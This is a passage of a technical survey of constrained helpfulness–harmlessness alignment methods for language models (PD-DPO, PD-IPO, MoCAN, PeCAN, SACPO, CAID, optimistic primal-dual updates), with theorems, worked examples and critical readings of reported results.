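Theorem 1 states that, for a fixed λ, minimising the PD-DPO loss gives the same set of optimal solutions as fitting a reward model and a cost model to the same pairs and then maximising the Lagrangian. The proof uses the fact that every candidate model implies a cost function. The model's loss equals that cost function's loss on the harmlessness verdicts, so minimising one minimises the other. Skipping the reward and cost models therefore does not change the optimal solutions, but PD-DPO inherits every error that the fitted scores would have had.

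Theorem 2 covers the whole procedure over K rounds. Write J for the reward minus the KL penalty, C for the largest possible absolute cost, Λ for a known upper bound on the optimal multiplier, λ₁ for the starting multiplier and λ_min for the floor. With high probability, the output satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{out}}) \le O\!\left(\frac{\lambda_1 C}{\sqrt K} + B + \lambda_{\min}C\right),$$

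$$\mathbb{E}[c]-b \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{C}{\Lambda\sqrt K}\left(\frac{(\lambda_1-2\Lambda)^2}{\lambda_1}+\lambda_1\right) + \frac{B}{\Lambda}\right).$$

The first line bounds the loss in the objective, and the second bounds the constraint violation. The theorem sets the threshold b to 0. The terms with √K come from searching for the multiplier gradually, and quadrupling the number of rounds halves them. The term λ_min C comes from keeping λ above zero even when the constraint has slack.

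The quantity B measures the error that comes from the data, and it has two parts. The first is the error in estimating the average cost, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled answers and of the number of labels per answer. Two factors multiply this error. One depends on the largest importance weight. The other grows rapidly with C, reaching 150 at C = 5, because a small error in the share z becomes a large error in the log-odds when labels are nearly unanimous. The second part of B is the error in learning rewards and costs from comparisons, which is large when the optimal model or one of the trained models often produces responses that the dataset hardly covers.

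The bounds do not give usable numbers for a language model. B grows with the number of possible prompts and responses, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ answers that are just ten tokens long. If rewards, costs and Λ are all at most 1 and β = 0.1, the general cap on the importance weight is e⁶⁰. The proof also assumes that every probability can be adjusted freely, which is not true of a neural network. The guarantee applies to an equal mixture of the models from all K rounds, so a user would have to pick one of them at random for each answer. The theorem is still useful as a list of what can go wrong, and it does not require knowing the optimal multiplier beforehand.

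Du and colleagues remove the dependence on coverage with an online variant that collects new verdicts during training. The variant adds a bonus to the score of rarely compared responses, so the model produces them more often. They tested it on an artificial problem with 30 prompts and 10 responses, in which the best safe response had a reward of 1.95 but rarely appeared in the original data. Two tempting responses had rewards of 1.6 and costs of 1. Over 20 runs, the offline method failed to find the best response, while the online variant did better and met the cost limit. The online method does not yet have a neural-network version.

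### PD-IPO limits a probability

All of this relies on the Bradley–Terry model, for costs as well as rewards. The second method, PD-IPO, does without it by building on identity preference optimisation (IPO), an existing relative of DPO. It has no hidden scores. For each answer it uses a^r, the probability that annotators find it more helpful than a random answer from the reference model, and a^c, the probability that they find it more harmful than such an answer. The constrained problem becomes

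$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[a^r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[a^c(x,y)\big]\le b.$$

Here the threshold b lies between 0 and 1 and can be interpreted without safe/unsafe labels. Counting ties as half, the reference model compared with itself always averages 0.5, so b = 0.45 requires the trained model to be more harmful than the reference model in at most 45% of comparisons. In the running example, a^c is 0.754 for A and 0.373 for B and C, so a limit of 0.45 allows A up to about 20% of the time. But the limit is relative, so a model can satisfy it and still be dangerous if nearly everything the reference model writes is dangerous.

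The loss follows from the same rearrangement as before. Let h(y, y′) be the difference ρ(y) − ρ(y′) between the log ratios of two answers. For the reward-only optimum, this is the difference in a^r divided by β. For the optimum at a given λ, it is that same quantity minus λ/β times the difference in a^c. Subtracting one from the other removes the reward:

$$h_r(y,y') - h_\lambda(y,y') = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big(a^c(x,y)-a^c(x,y')\big).$$

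PD-IPO first trains a reward-only model to obtain h_r. It then fits a second model's h to this equation by minimising the squared error over pairs of answers. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the target for h is always finite, and the squared error avoids DPO's problem with unanimous verdicts.

Two further theorems parallel those for PD-DPO. The first shows that the squared-error loss and the new Lagrangian have the same optimal models. The second bounds how far the objective falls short of its optimum and how much the constraint is violated, in terms of the errors from running a finite number of rounds, estimating the two probabilities and importance weighting. The method has stricter data requirements, though, because estimating a^r and a^c for one answer takes many comparisons with other answers to the same prompt, which standard preference datasets rarely have.

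### How well PD-DPO and PD-IPO work

Du and colleagues trained three base models, Alpaca-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored their answers with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The table gives the results for two of the base models on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, with the sign of the cost restored so that lower is safer. SafeDPO is a simpler method that swaps winner and loser when the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe.

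| Method | Llama3-8B cost | Llama3-8B reward | Qwen2.5-7B cost | Qwen2.5-7B reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.2 | −0.2 |
| SafeDPO | −13.0 | 1.1 | −8.1 | 0.8 |
| SACPO | 0.2 | −1.4 | −6.8 | 2.3 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 1 | −5.6 | 3.6 | −5.1 | 4.8 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 2 | −12.2 | 2.8 | −7.4 | 2.7 |
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | −13.6 | 2.6 | −8.3 | 1.7 |
| PD-IPO, λ = 0.75 | −16.1 | 6.2 | −17.1 | 3.2 |

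Raising λ lowers both cost and reward on both base models, as the theory predicts. At λ = 3, PD-DPO's cost is no higher than SafeDPO's, and its reward is higher. PD-IPO has the lowest cost throughout, and on Llama3-8B it also has the highest reward. Each figure comes from one training run, so the 95% intervals (at most about ±1 point) reflect only the choice of test prompts. On Alpaca-7B, a second evaluation with GPT-4 as the judge agreed with the automatic scores.

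The gap between PD-DPO and SACPO should be interpreted cautiously, because the two methods minimise the same loss for a fixed λ. SACPO's setting corresponds to λ = 4 and PD-DPO uses a similar λ = 3, yet their costs on Llama3-8B are 0.2 and −13.6. Such a difference must come from how the training was run. The listed settings suggest batch size as one possible cause, since PD-DPO processed 8 pairs per update on each graphics processor and SACPO processed 32. With one pass through the data and the same learning rate, PD-DPO would make about four times as many updates.

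Differences other than the loss could also explain PD-IPO's lead over PD-DPO. PD-IPO used new comparisons among sampled answers, with 1,000 comparisons per answer to estimate each probability, while PD-DPO learned from a fixed set of about 27,000 pairs. The PD-IPO code also averages log-probabilities over tokens, whereas the derivation sums them. For answers of 100 tokens, this is roughly equivalent to dividing β by 100, so the model may move much further from the reference than the nominal β suggests. A model that moves further can score higher with an automatic judge without improving as much for human readers.

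Every trained model in the table used a fixed weight, so the table tests the losses but not the multiplier updates. The adaptive version of PD-DPO started from the model trained with λ = 2 and trained for 20 more steps, which took less than an hour. It used a fixed set of 1,024 labelled pairs to estimate the cost, raising λ when the estimate was above the threshold and lowering it when the estimate was below. Du and colleagues report a better trade-off than with fixed weights. Raising the ceiling on λ from 5 to 30 made no difference, because λ never reached 5.

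Loosening the threshold consistently increased reward, but the threshold applied to a label-based estimate of cost, which was not in the same units as the evaluated cost. On Alpaca-7B, a threshold of 1.16 gave an average cost of −12.2 according to the cost model and a reward of 1.4. At 1.20 the figures were −10.1 and 2.4, and at 1.40 they were −0.8 and 8.1. Anyone who wants a particular average cost from the evaluation model would still have to find the matching threshold by trial and error.

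## Can the multiplier be found before the model is trained?

C-DPO and PD-DPO find the multiplier λ by repeatedly training a model, estimating its average cost and adjusting λ. With a KL penalty, the optimal model for any λ is the reference model reweighted by known scores. An engineer can work out that model's average cost from scored reference outputs, and so can search for the right λ before training.

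### The dual function needs only reference outputs

The dual function introduced earlier contains a sum over every possible output, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Such a sum is an average under the reference model:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-b)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Anyone with the reference model can draw samples and average over them, since listing every possible text is impossible. The trained model does not appear in the formula because the best model for each λ has already been derived algebraically.

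In the running example, with β = 1 and a threshold of 0, the dual function is

$$D(\lambda) = \log\frac{e^{2-\lambda}+e^{1+\lambda}+e^{\lambda}}{3}.$$

The dual function equals 1.309 at λ = 0. Setting its derivative to zero gives e^(2−λ) = e^(1+λ) + e^λ, so λ = 1 − ½ log(e + 1), or about 0.343, where it equals 1.251. The repeated updates in the first section reached the same multiplier.

The search is easy because D is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. The convexity holds because each exponent is linear in λ, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is always convex. The slope of D, which is b minus the average cost of the model π_λ, therefore never decreases as λ grows. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this property to find λ by binary search in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. If the slope at λ = 0 is zero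 or positive, the constraint has no effect and λ stays at zero. Otherwise, they repeatedly halve an interval to find where the slope crosses zero.

To estimate the slope, draw K answers to each prompt from the reference model, score them, and give answer i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big((r_i-\lambda c_i)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big((r_j-\lambda c_j)/\beta\big)}.$$

The weighted mean of the costs, averaged over prompts, estimates the average cost of π_λ. Trying another λ takes only arithmetic on the stored scores. PD-DPO also reweights reference answers, but it computes the weights by comparing a trained model's probabilities with those of the reference. The weights here are computed from the scores alone, without likelihoods, so a method called CGM-reward can use a similar idea for other generators.

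### MoCAN: scores first, then one round of DPO

Huang and colleagues built two training methods on this dual function. The first, MoCAN, needs a reference model, a set of prompts, a reward model, a cost model, β and a margin m. The margin is the amount by which the trained model's average cost must fall below the reference model's, so the threshold b is the reference model's average cost minus m. MoCAN has two stages, a search for λ (steps 1 and 2) and a single round of training (steps 3 and 4):

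1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the reference model, and score each for reward and cost.
2. Minimise the estimated dual function to get λ.
3. Take pairs of answers and draw a winner for each at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability for the score r − λc.
4. Run DPO on these artificial labels, which Huang and colleagues call pseudo-preferences.

The random draw in step 3 avoids the shortcut in C-DPO's implementation, which always picks the answer with the higher combined score. At λ = 0.343, MoCAN labels A as better than B 58% of the time, as the theory requires. If the engineer later changes the margin or β, the scores from step 1 can be reused.

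The theory assumes that some model satisfies the constraint with room to spare and that the scores are bounded. Costs must also differ between answers to the same prompt, since otherwise no reweighting could change the average cost. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and no weighted combination of the costs may be constant across answers, because different sets of multipliers would then produce the same model. Under these conditions the optimal multipliers are unique, and gradient descent converges to them at a geometric rate once it is near. Huang and colleagues give β/G as a safe step size, where G is the largest absolute cost, but a cost between −G and G can have a variance as large as G², so the safe step is β/G². This agrees with the earlier example, in which costs ten times larger made a step of size 1 oscillate.

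### PeCAN: log ratios in place of scores

The second method, PeCAN, is for engineers who have preference labels but no scoring models. It first runs DPO twice from the same reference, once on the helpfulness labels and once on the safety labels. The log ratios of the resulting models to the reference are ρ_r and ρ_s, respectively. If both runs reach their optimum, βρ_r equals the reward and βρ_s equals minus the cost, each up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

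That unknown term would spoil a fixed threshold on cost, but it cancels when the constraint compares the trained model with the reference model. PeCAN can therefore find λ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\rho_r(y)+\lambda\big(\rho_s(y)+d-m/\beta\big)\Big)\right], \qquad d=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_s\big),$$

where π_s is the safety-aligned model. The average that defines d is over reference outputs, so the same samples provide it.

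In the running example, the safety-aligned model gives A a probability of 0.063 and gives B and C 0.468 each. The log ratios are −1.660, 0.340 and 0.340, and d is 0.327. A threshold of 0 corresponds to a margin of −1/3 because the reference model's average cost is −1/3. The bracket that multiplies λ is then −1, 1 and 1. These values are exactly the negatives of the true costs, so PeCAN also finds λ = 0.343. The last stage is the same as in MoCAN, with the pseudo-preferences drawn from β(ρ_r + λρ_s). PeCAN therefore runs DPO three times, and none of these runs is inside a loop over λ.

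### Predicted and measured safety

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, using a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test pairs. They treated the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF as the true scores. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts to compute the dual function. For each of eight margins, they then computed the multiplier and trained a MoCAN model with β = 0.1. The table compares the predicted fall in average cost, relative to the reference model, with the fall measured on test prompts.

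| λ | Predicted fall in cost | Measured fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions lie within the interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. This is good evidence that a useful multiplier can be chosen from reference samples, at least for this model and these scores. The predictions and measurements come from the same cost model, so the table does not test whether people would find the answers safer.

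With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods tested, including single-objective DPO and the first Safe RLHF model. PeCAN did slightly worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its first two DPO models, whose log ratios gave less accurate probabilities for human preferences than the scoring models did.

Aligning one model took about 15 hours on a single 48 GB GPU. Huang and colleagues claim this is at least 25% less time than earlier constrained methods take, but the running times they compare against come from different models and hardware. A stronger argument is that MoCAN trains only once, whereas iterative methods need new training and new samples every time λ changes.

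### Too few reference answers

The estimate of λ is biased when each prompt has only a few answers, because the formula takes the logarithm of an estimated average. Adding prompts does not remove this bias. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the bias but say the estimate settles quickly as the number of answers per prompt grows. In their tests, about 600 prompts were enough for reasonably large margins. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimated multiplier was too large, particularly for strict margins, so they advise giving the number of answers per prompt priority over the number of prompts.

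The error can also go the other way. Suppose that there are very many prompts and that each has the rewards, costs and reference probabilities of the running example. The multiplier that minimises the estimated dual function then depends on how many answers the engineer draws for each prompt:

| Answers per prompt | λ for a threshold of 0 | λ for a threshold of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.48 |
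| 4 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| Unlimited | 0.343 | 1.04 |

Reweighting can only choose among the answers drawn, so a small sample understates how far training will move the model. With the threshold at 0, the harm comes from the reward pulling the model towards answer A. Two answers per prompt are too few to reveal that pull, so the estimated λ is 0, and a model trained with it has an average cost of 0.33, above the threshold. With the threshold at −0.6, well below the reference model's cost of −0.33, the small sample makes the penalty look weaker than it is, so the estimated λ is too large. Huang and colleagues observed only overestimates of λ, which are the safer kind of error.

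Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in λ. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Another shrinks with the square root of K, the number of answers per prompt, but its constant grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. For the running example, with λ limited to 0.75, the bound requires about 90 billion answers per prompt to keep that part of the slope error below 0.1, although four answers are enough to bring it down to 0.08. The theorem therefore shows that the estimate converges but does not help in choosing a sample size. As a safeguard, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times and using one of the higher resulting values of λ, though they do not analyse this theoretically.

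Another difficulty with language models is that the best answers may be rare in the reference model's output. In the last section's example, training made a 100-token answer 131 times as likely. If the same is true of all the trained model's answers, they make up less than 1% of the reference model's output, and a sample of 128 from the reference model contains about one of them.

A small β makes this worse. At β = 0.1, a one-point lead in the combined score multiplies an answer's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The highest-scoring of 128 answers will then often carry nearly all the weight, so the predicted cost is close to that answer's cost. The predictions in the table above are therefore probably good partly because of how far DPO happened to move the models, which the dual function does not determine.

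### Using the multiplier without training

Chittepu and colleagues use the calibrated score without changing the model. In best-of-N sampling, the reference model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest r − λc. They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B on BeaverTails prompts. Multipliers below the calibrated value violated the cost limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

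Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ as the exact solution for best-of-N, which is too strong. Picking the single best answer matches the reweighted sample only when β is small. In the running example, best-of-4 at λ = 0.343 returns A whenever A appears among the four answers, which happens 80% of the time and gives an average cost of 0.60 instead of 0. For methods that steer generation token by token, they call the calibrated score a heuristic.

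According to the Safe RLHF scoring models, best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as safe, while Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the best-of-N answers barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That explains the flat ratings, but it means the evidence for the calibration comes only from automatic scores by a single family of models.

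### Errors in the score models

The dual function treats the reward and cost models as correct. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in them do limited damage. They take two answers from the reference model, compare the estimated difference in cost with the true one, and call the root-mean-square error ε. The trained model can then exceed the true limit by at most

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{W}}{\sqrt 2}\;\varepsilon, \qquad W=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

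W is the average factor by which training has made the model's own answers more likely. In the running example, W is 1.21 at the optimum, so the excess is at most 1.48ε. If the trained model's answers are typically 131 times as likely as before, the bound is about 8.8ε. A cost model that looks accurate on ordinary reference answers can therefore still allow a substantial violation, because training favours answers on which nobody has checked the cost model.

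A similar bound holds for the loss in the objective, but only if the true best model also satisfies the constraint under the estimated costs. This condition can fail if the cost model is too strict. The theorem also assumes that λ exactly minimises the estimated dual function, so its bounds don't include the sampling errors described above.

### SACPO aligns for one goal at a time

The stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, SACPO, simplifies the training instead of the search for λ. It runs DPO on helpfulness pairs, then runs DPO again on safety pairs with the first model as the new reference. This reaches the constrained optimum because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials:

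$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,r/\beta}}_{\propto\;\pi_r}\; e^{-\lambda c/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_r\,\exp\!\left(\frac{-c}{\beta/\lambda}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the target of DPO on the safety pairs, with the reward-aligned model π_r as the reference. As in PD-DPO, β/λ replaces β.

In the running example, the first stage gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The second stage, with β/λ = 2.91, multiplies 0.665 by 0.709 and the other two by 1.410. Normalising gives 0.500, 0.366 and 0.134, which is the constrained optimum found earlier.

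The derivation works for the KL penalty used throughout but not for other measures of distance, because their solutions do not factor in this way. The dual method of Huang and colleagues extends to a wider family of penalties. SACPO is more flexible about data, since its two stages can use different prompts and even different algorithms, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable. A developer can also start from a published model already aligned for helpfulness.

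### Averaging weights to tune the trade-off

SACPO needs λ for its second stage but has no procedure for finding it, which Wachi and colleagues call an unresolved issue. They advise against updating λ during training, because measuring a language model's performance is noisy and repeated training is slow. Their practical variant, P-SACPO, trains one safety-aligned model with a deliberately large multiplier, then averages its network weights with those of the helpfulness-aligned model, in proportions q and 1 − q respectively. Changing the trade-off then takes a quick merge instead of another training run.

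They justify the averaging by its success elsewhere with models that share a starting point. The tilted distribution suggests another reason, since the log-probability of an answer under π_λ is linear in λ, apart from the normalising constant. Averaging the log-probabilities of the models for λ = 0 and λ = 10 in proportions 1 − q and q, then normalising, therefore gives exactly the model for λ = 10q. Averaging network weights would do the same if log-probabilities were linear in those weights, which is at best roughly true for two similar networks.

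Wachi and colleagues trained the reproduced Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, with β = 0.1 in the first stage. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the starting model, for helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and for safety on 83 prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The prompt sets were separate because a cautious model tends to be rated as more helpful than it is on provocative prompts. The table shows the win rates, with λ calculated from the second-stage β.

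| Model | λ | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first round | learned | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 0 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| SACPO | 1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO | 2 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO | 4 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO | 10 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.25 | – | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.5 | – | 78.7% | 65.1% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | – | 76.4% | 76.8% |

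At λ = 2, SACPO is about as harmless as the Safe RLHF model, and its helpfulness win rate is 13 percentage points higher. P-SACPO is even more helpful at similar levels of safety. However, P-SACPO does not reproduce the models for intermediate multipliers. With q = 0.25, which would correspond to λ = 2.5, the averaged model is more helpful and less safe than SACPO at either λ = 2 or λ = 4.

The standard deviations in the paper, mostly about one percentage point or less, come from asking GPT-4 to grade the same answers three times. The choice of prompts adds a standard error of about 5 points to a win rate measured on 83 prompts, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

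In theory, the order of the two stages makes no difference. Wachi and colleagues found broadly similar results when they put safety first, except for one poor model with win rates of 42.8% and 69.6%, which they could not definitely explain. The reason may be its second-stage β of 0.01. With safety first, this β sets the strength of the reward, so the model's theoretical target has a KL penalty ten times weaker than that of any model in the table. Only one safety-first model has the same target as a model in the table, with β = 0.1 and λ = 10. Its win rates were 67.2% and 80.7%, compared with 62.7% and 79.3% in the usual order, which fits the theory.

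The choice of algorithm mattered more. KTO worked well for helpfulness when DPO for safety followed it. When the order was reversed, with DPO for helpfulness and then KTO for safety, harmlessness was between 45% and 53%, hardly different from the starting model. Wachi and colleagues suspect that KTO does not suit safety alignment, but they do not establish why.

### How much an error in λ matters

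Neither SACPO nor P-SACPO estimates whether the model meets a stated limit. Huang and colleagues object that SACPO's conservative multiplier may not solve the original problem. However, the dual function can supply the λ that SACPO's second stage requires if the engineer has a reward model and a cost model, or log ratios to replace them.

Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on SACPO's loss in the objective and on its constraint violation. Both bounds grow exponentially with the error in λ divided by β, and with the uncertainty in the reward and cost. The bound on the objective is loose, because even when λ, the reward and the cost are exactly right, it allows a loss of λ(B + b), where B is a limit on the size of the reward and cost. In the running example, with B = 2, it allows a loss of 0.69, although the true loss is zero.

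The same paper warns against the "scalarization fallacy" described in the first section, yet SACPO fixes λ. This is consistent with the warning because the KL penalty leaves only one best model for each λ. The original objection to fixing λ, explained in the constrained reinforcement learning paper *ReLOAD* (2023), is that the best policy under a constraint may have to choose actions at random, whereas a problem with a single fixed reward always has a best policy that does not. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the constrained solution is always among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, so knowing that multiplier is enough to find the solution when there is only one maximiser.

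Wachi and colleagues cite *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) for the fallacy. That paper likewise notes that regularisation has let methods based on the dual problem end with nearly optimal policies.

Part of the objection still holds when β is small. In the running example with β = 1, setting λ too low by 0.05 raises the average cost from 0 to about 0.05. With β = 0.1, the value used in both sets of experiments, the right multiplier is 0.5, and the same error raises the average cost to 0.46. Across many prompts the change would be more gradual, since the answers switch rank at different values of λ for different prompts. But a method that fixes λ in advance has no step to detect the error, so someone still has to measure the trained model's cost.

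## Does the trained model satisfy the constraint?

An optimal multiplier does not guarantee that the trained model stays within the limit. The network may be unable to represent the tilted distribution, and training may oscillate around the solution instead of converging to it. Even when training works, the measured cost is an estimate from a limited sample and an imperfect cost model. The average cost can also be low even when many answers are harmful.

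### A network cannot represent every distribution

The formulas for the optimal multiplier assume that training can reach any probability distribution. Suppose instead that the network in the running example always gives B and C equal probability. At λ = 0.343, the best multiplier over all distributions, this network gives A a probability of 0.530 and has an average cost of 0.06, which is over the limit of 0. The best multiplier for this network is 0.403.

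A different multiplier solves the problem here, but sometimes no multiplier does. For example, a network might be able to represent only the models for λ = 0 and λ = 1 in the first section's table. The λ = 0 model breaks the limit, so the best feasible objective is 0.877, from the λ = 1 model. The dual function is the larger of the two models' Lagrangians, and its minimum is 1.151, at λ = 0.477, where they are equal. The difference of about 0.27 is a duality gap in parameter space, which arises because the network's weights cannot produce the models in between.

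Zhang and colleagues bound this gap with a number ν that measures how well the network can imitate an arbitrary distribution. For every distribution, some setting of the weights must come within ν of it for each prompt, both in total probability difference and in KL divergence to the reference. If M is the largest absolute value of the reward and of the cost minus its threshold, then

$$0 \;\le\; D_\theta^* - P_\theta^* \;\le\; (M + \beta + M\lambda_\nu)\,\nu.$$

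Here D\*_θ is the lowest dual value for the network, P\*_θ is the best objective among feasible networks, and λ_ν is the optimal multiplier for the threshold tightened by Mν. The theorem requires some network to satisfy this tighter threshold with some margin.

The bound on the average cost is weaker because it shrinks only with the square root of ν. If a network imitates distributions 100 times more closely, the bound on its cost error is only 10 times smaller. Zhang and colleagues argue that ν is small for large networks but do not estimate it, so the theorems show how the errors scale but give no figure for any real model.

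The CAID method measures the trained network's cost and adjusts λ accordingly. It starts from the value of λ that Huang and colleagues' one-shot method computes from reference outputs. After each pass of DPO, CAID uses the current model to sample 64 answers to each of 600 prompts, scores them and updates λ. The next pass uses pseudo-preferences drawn with the new λ. A second version replaces the scoring models with log ratios, as PeCAN does.

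The experiments used Alpaca-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Safe RLHF scoring models, with four passes of DPO for each method. Aligning a model with CAID took about six hours, roughly two and a half hours longer than the one-shot method, because of the extra sampling and scoring. The table compares the required fall in average cost with the fall on test prompts, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Required fall | Fall with CAID | Fall with one-shot | Reward gain, CAID | Reward gain, one-shot |
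|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 0.35 (0.02 to 0.68) | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 1.88 (1.53 to 2.22) | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.48) | 2.29 (1.94 to 2.63) | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 6 | 6.15 (5.45 to 6.85) | 5.23 (4.87 to 5.60) | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 7.14 (6.44 to 7.84) | 6.50 (6.10 to 6.89) | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 8.73 (8.06 to 9.40) | 9.29 (8.87 to 9.70) | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 11.42 (10.97 to 11.87) | 9.57 (9.16 to 9.98) | 6.9 | 4.3 |

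The one-shot models miss the requirement in five of the seven cases, by up to 2.7 points. CAID misses it only at a threshold of 4, where its results exactly match those at 3. CAID also has the higher reward in every case. At a threshold of 9, CAID overshoots by 2.4 points and the one-shot method by only 0.6, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that CAID tracks all the thresholds more closely.

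In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the one-shot predictions were much more accurate, with the same base model, scoring models and β. How close DPO gets to its target depends on settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes. This sensitivity probably also explains CAID's advantage, because measuring the trained model captures every kind of training error. The advantage does not follow from the theorems, which give the one-shot method the tighter bound.

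In a second experiment, a Llama-2 model had to improve by set amounts on both harmlessness and humour. Zhang and colleagues tried 14 pairs of requirements and concluded that the model generally satisfies them. On the measured averages, it meets both requirements in 7 of the 14 cases, and most of the misses are small. This is expected when a method aims for exactly the required improvement, because random error then leaves many of the models short of it.

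### Updates can circle instead of settling

CAID trains the model for a full pass over the data before changing the multiplier λ. Safe RLHF and similar methods save time by changing the model and λ a little at every step, which can prevent both from converging.

A problem with two numbers shows the difficulty. Let one player choose x to maximise the product xy while the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size η, simultaneous gradient updates are

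$$x \leftarrow x + \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \eta x.$$

Each step moves the point (x, y) at right angles to the line joining it to the solution, so its distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + η²). Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.5, the point moves to (1, −0.5), (0.75, −1) and (0.25, −1.375), and after 20 steps it is 9.3 away.

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. With η = 0.01, the point circles the solution once in about 628 steps and ends 1.03 away from it, slightly farther than it started. The average of those points is only 0.005 from the solution, and many convergence guarantees apply to such averages. For a language model, the average is a mixture of all the models from training, as in the guarantee for PD-DPO, but developers usually deploy the last model.

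Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a matrix version of this problem to motivate an optimistic update, which extrapolates from the last two gradients. It replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_{t−1} is the previous gradient. In the two-number problem with η = 0.5, this update brings the point to within 0.015 of the solution after 20 steps.

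The full method makes two updates of the model and two of the multiplier in each round. It first computes provisional values from the previous round's information, then returns to the starting point and makes the actual updates using the provisional values. Li and colleagues prove that, over the set of all distributions, the last model and the last multiplier satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi_t)\big] + (\lambda^*-\hat\lambda_t)^2 \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

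The error therefore shrinks at least geometrically. The proof assumes that a strictly feasible model exists, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every permitted answer at least some fixed positive probability.

For a neural network, the result is weaker because the last model only approaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability. This weaker result also assumes that a small change in the weights produces a limited change in log-probabilities, and that some network is strictly feasible.

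Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between plain and optimistic updates with a problem that has one prompt and two answers. The rewards are 1 and 0, the costs are 0.7 and −0.3, the threshold is 0 and β is 0.05. A model satisfies the constraint if it gives the first answer at most 30% of the time. The reference model does so exactly 30% of the time and is the optimum, with a multiplier of 1. At a step size of 0.6, the plain updates oscillate indefinitely, while the optimistic ones converge.

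The step size is responsible for much of this difference. Write p for the probability of the first answer and ℓ for its log-odds. With simultaneous updates that follow the natural gradient, which scales each step by its effect on the model's probabilities, the plain rule is

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \eta\big(1-\lambda-0.05(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta(p-0.3).$$

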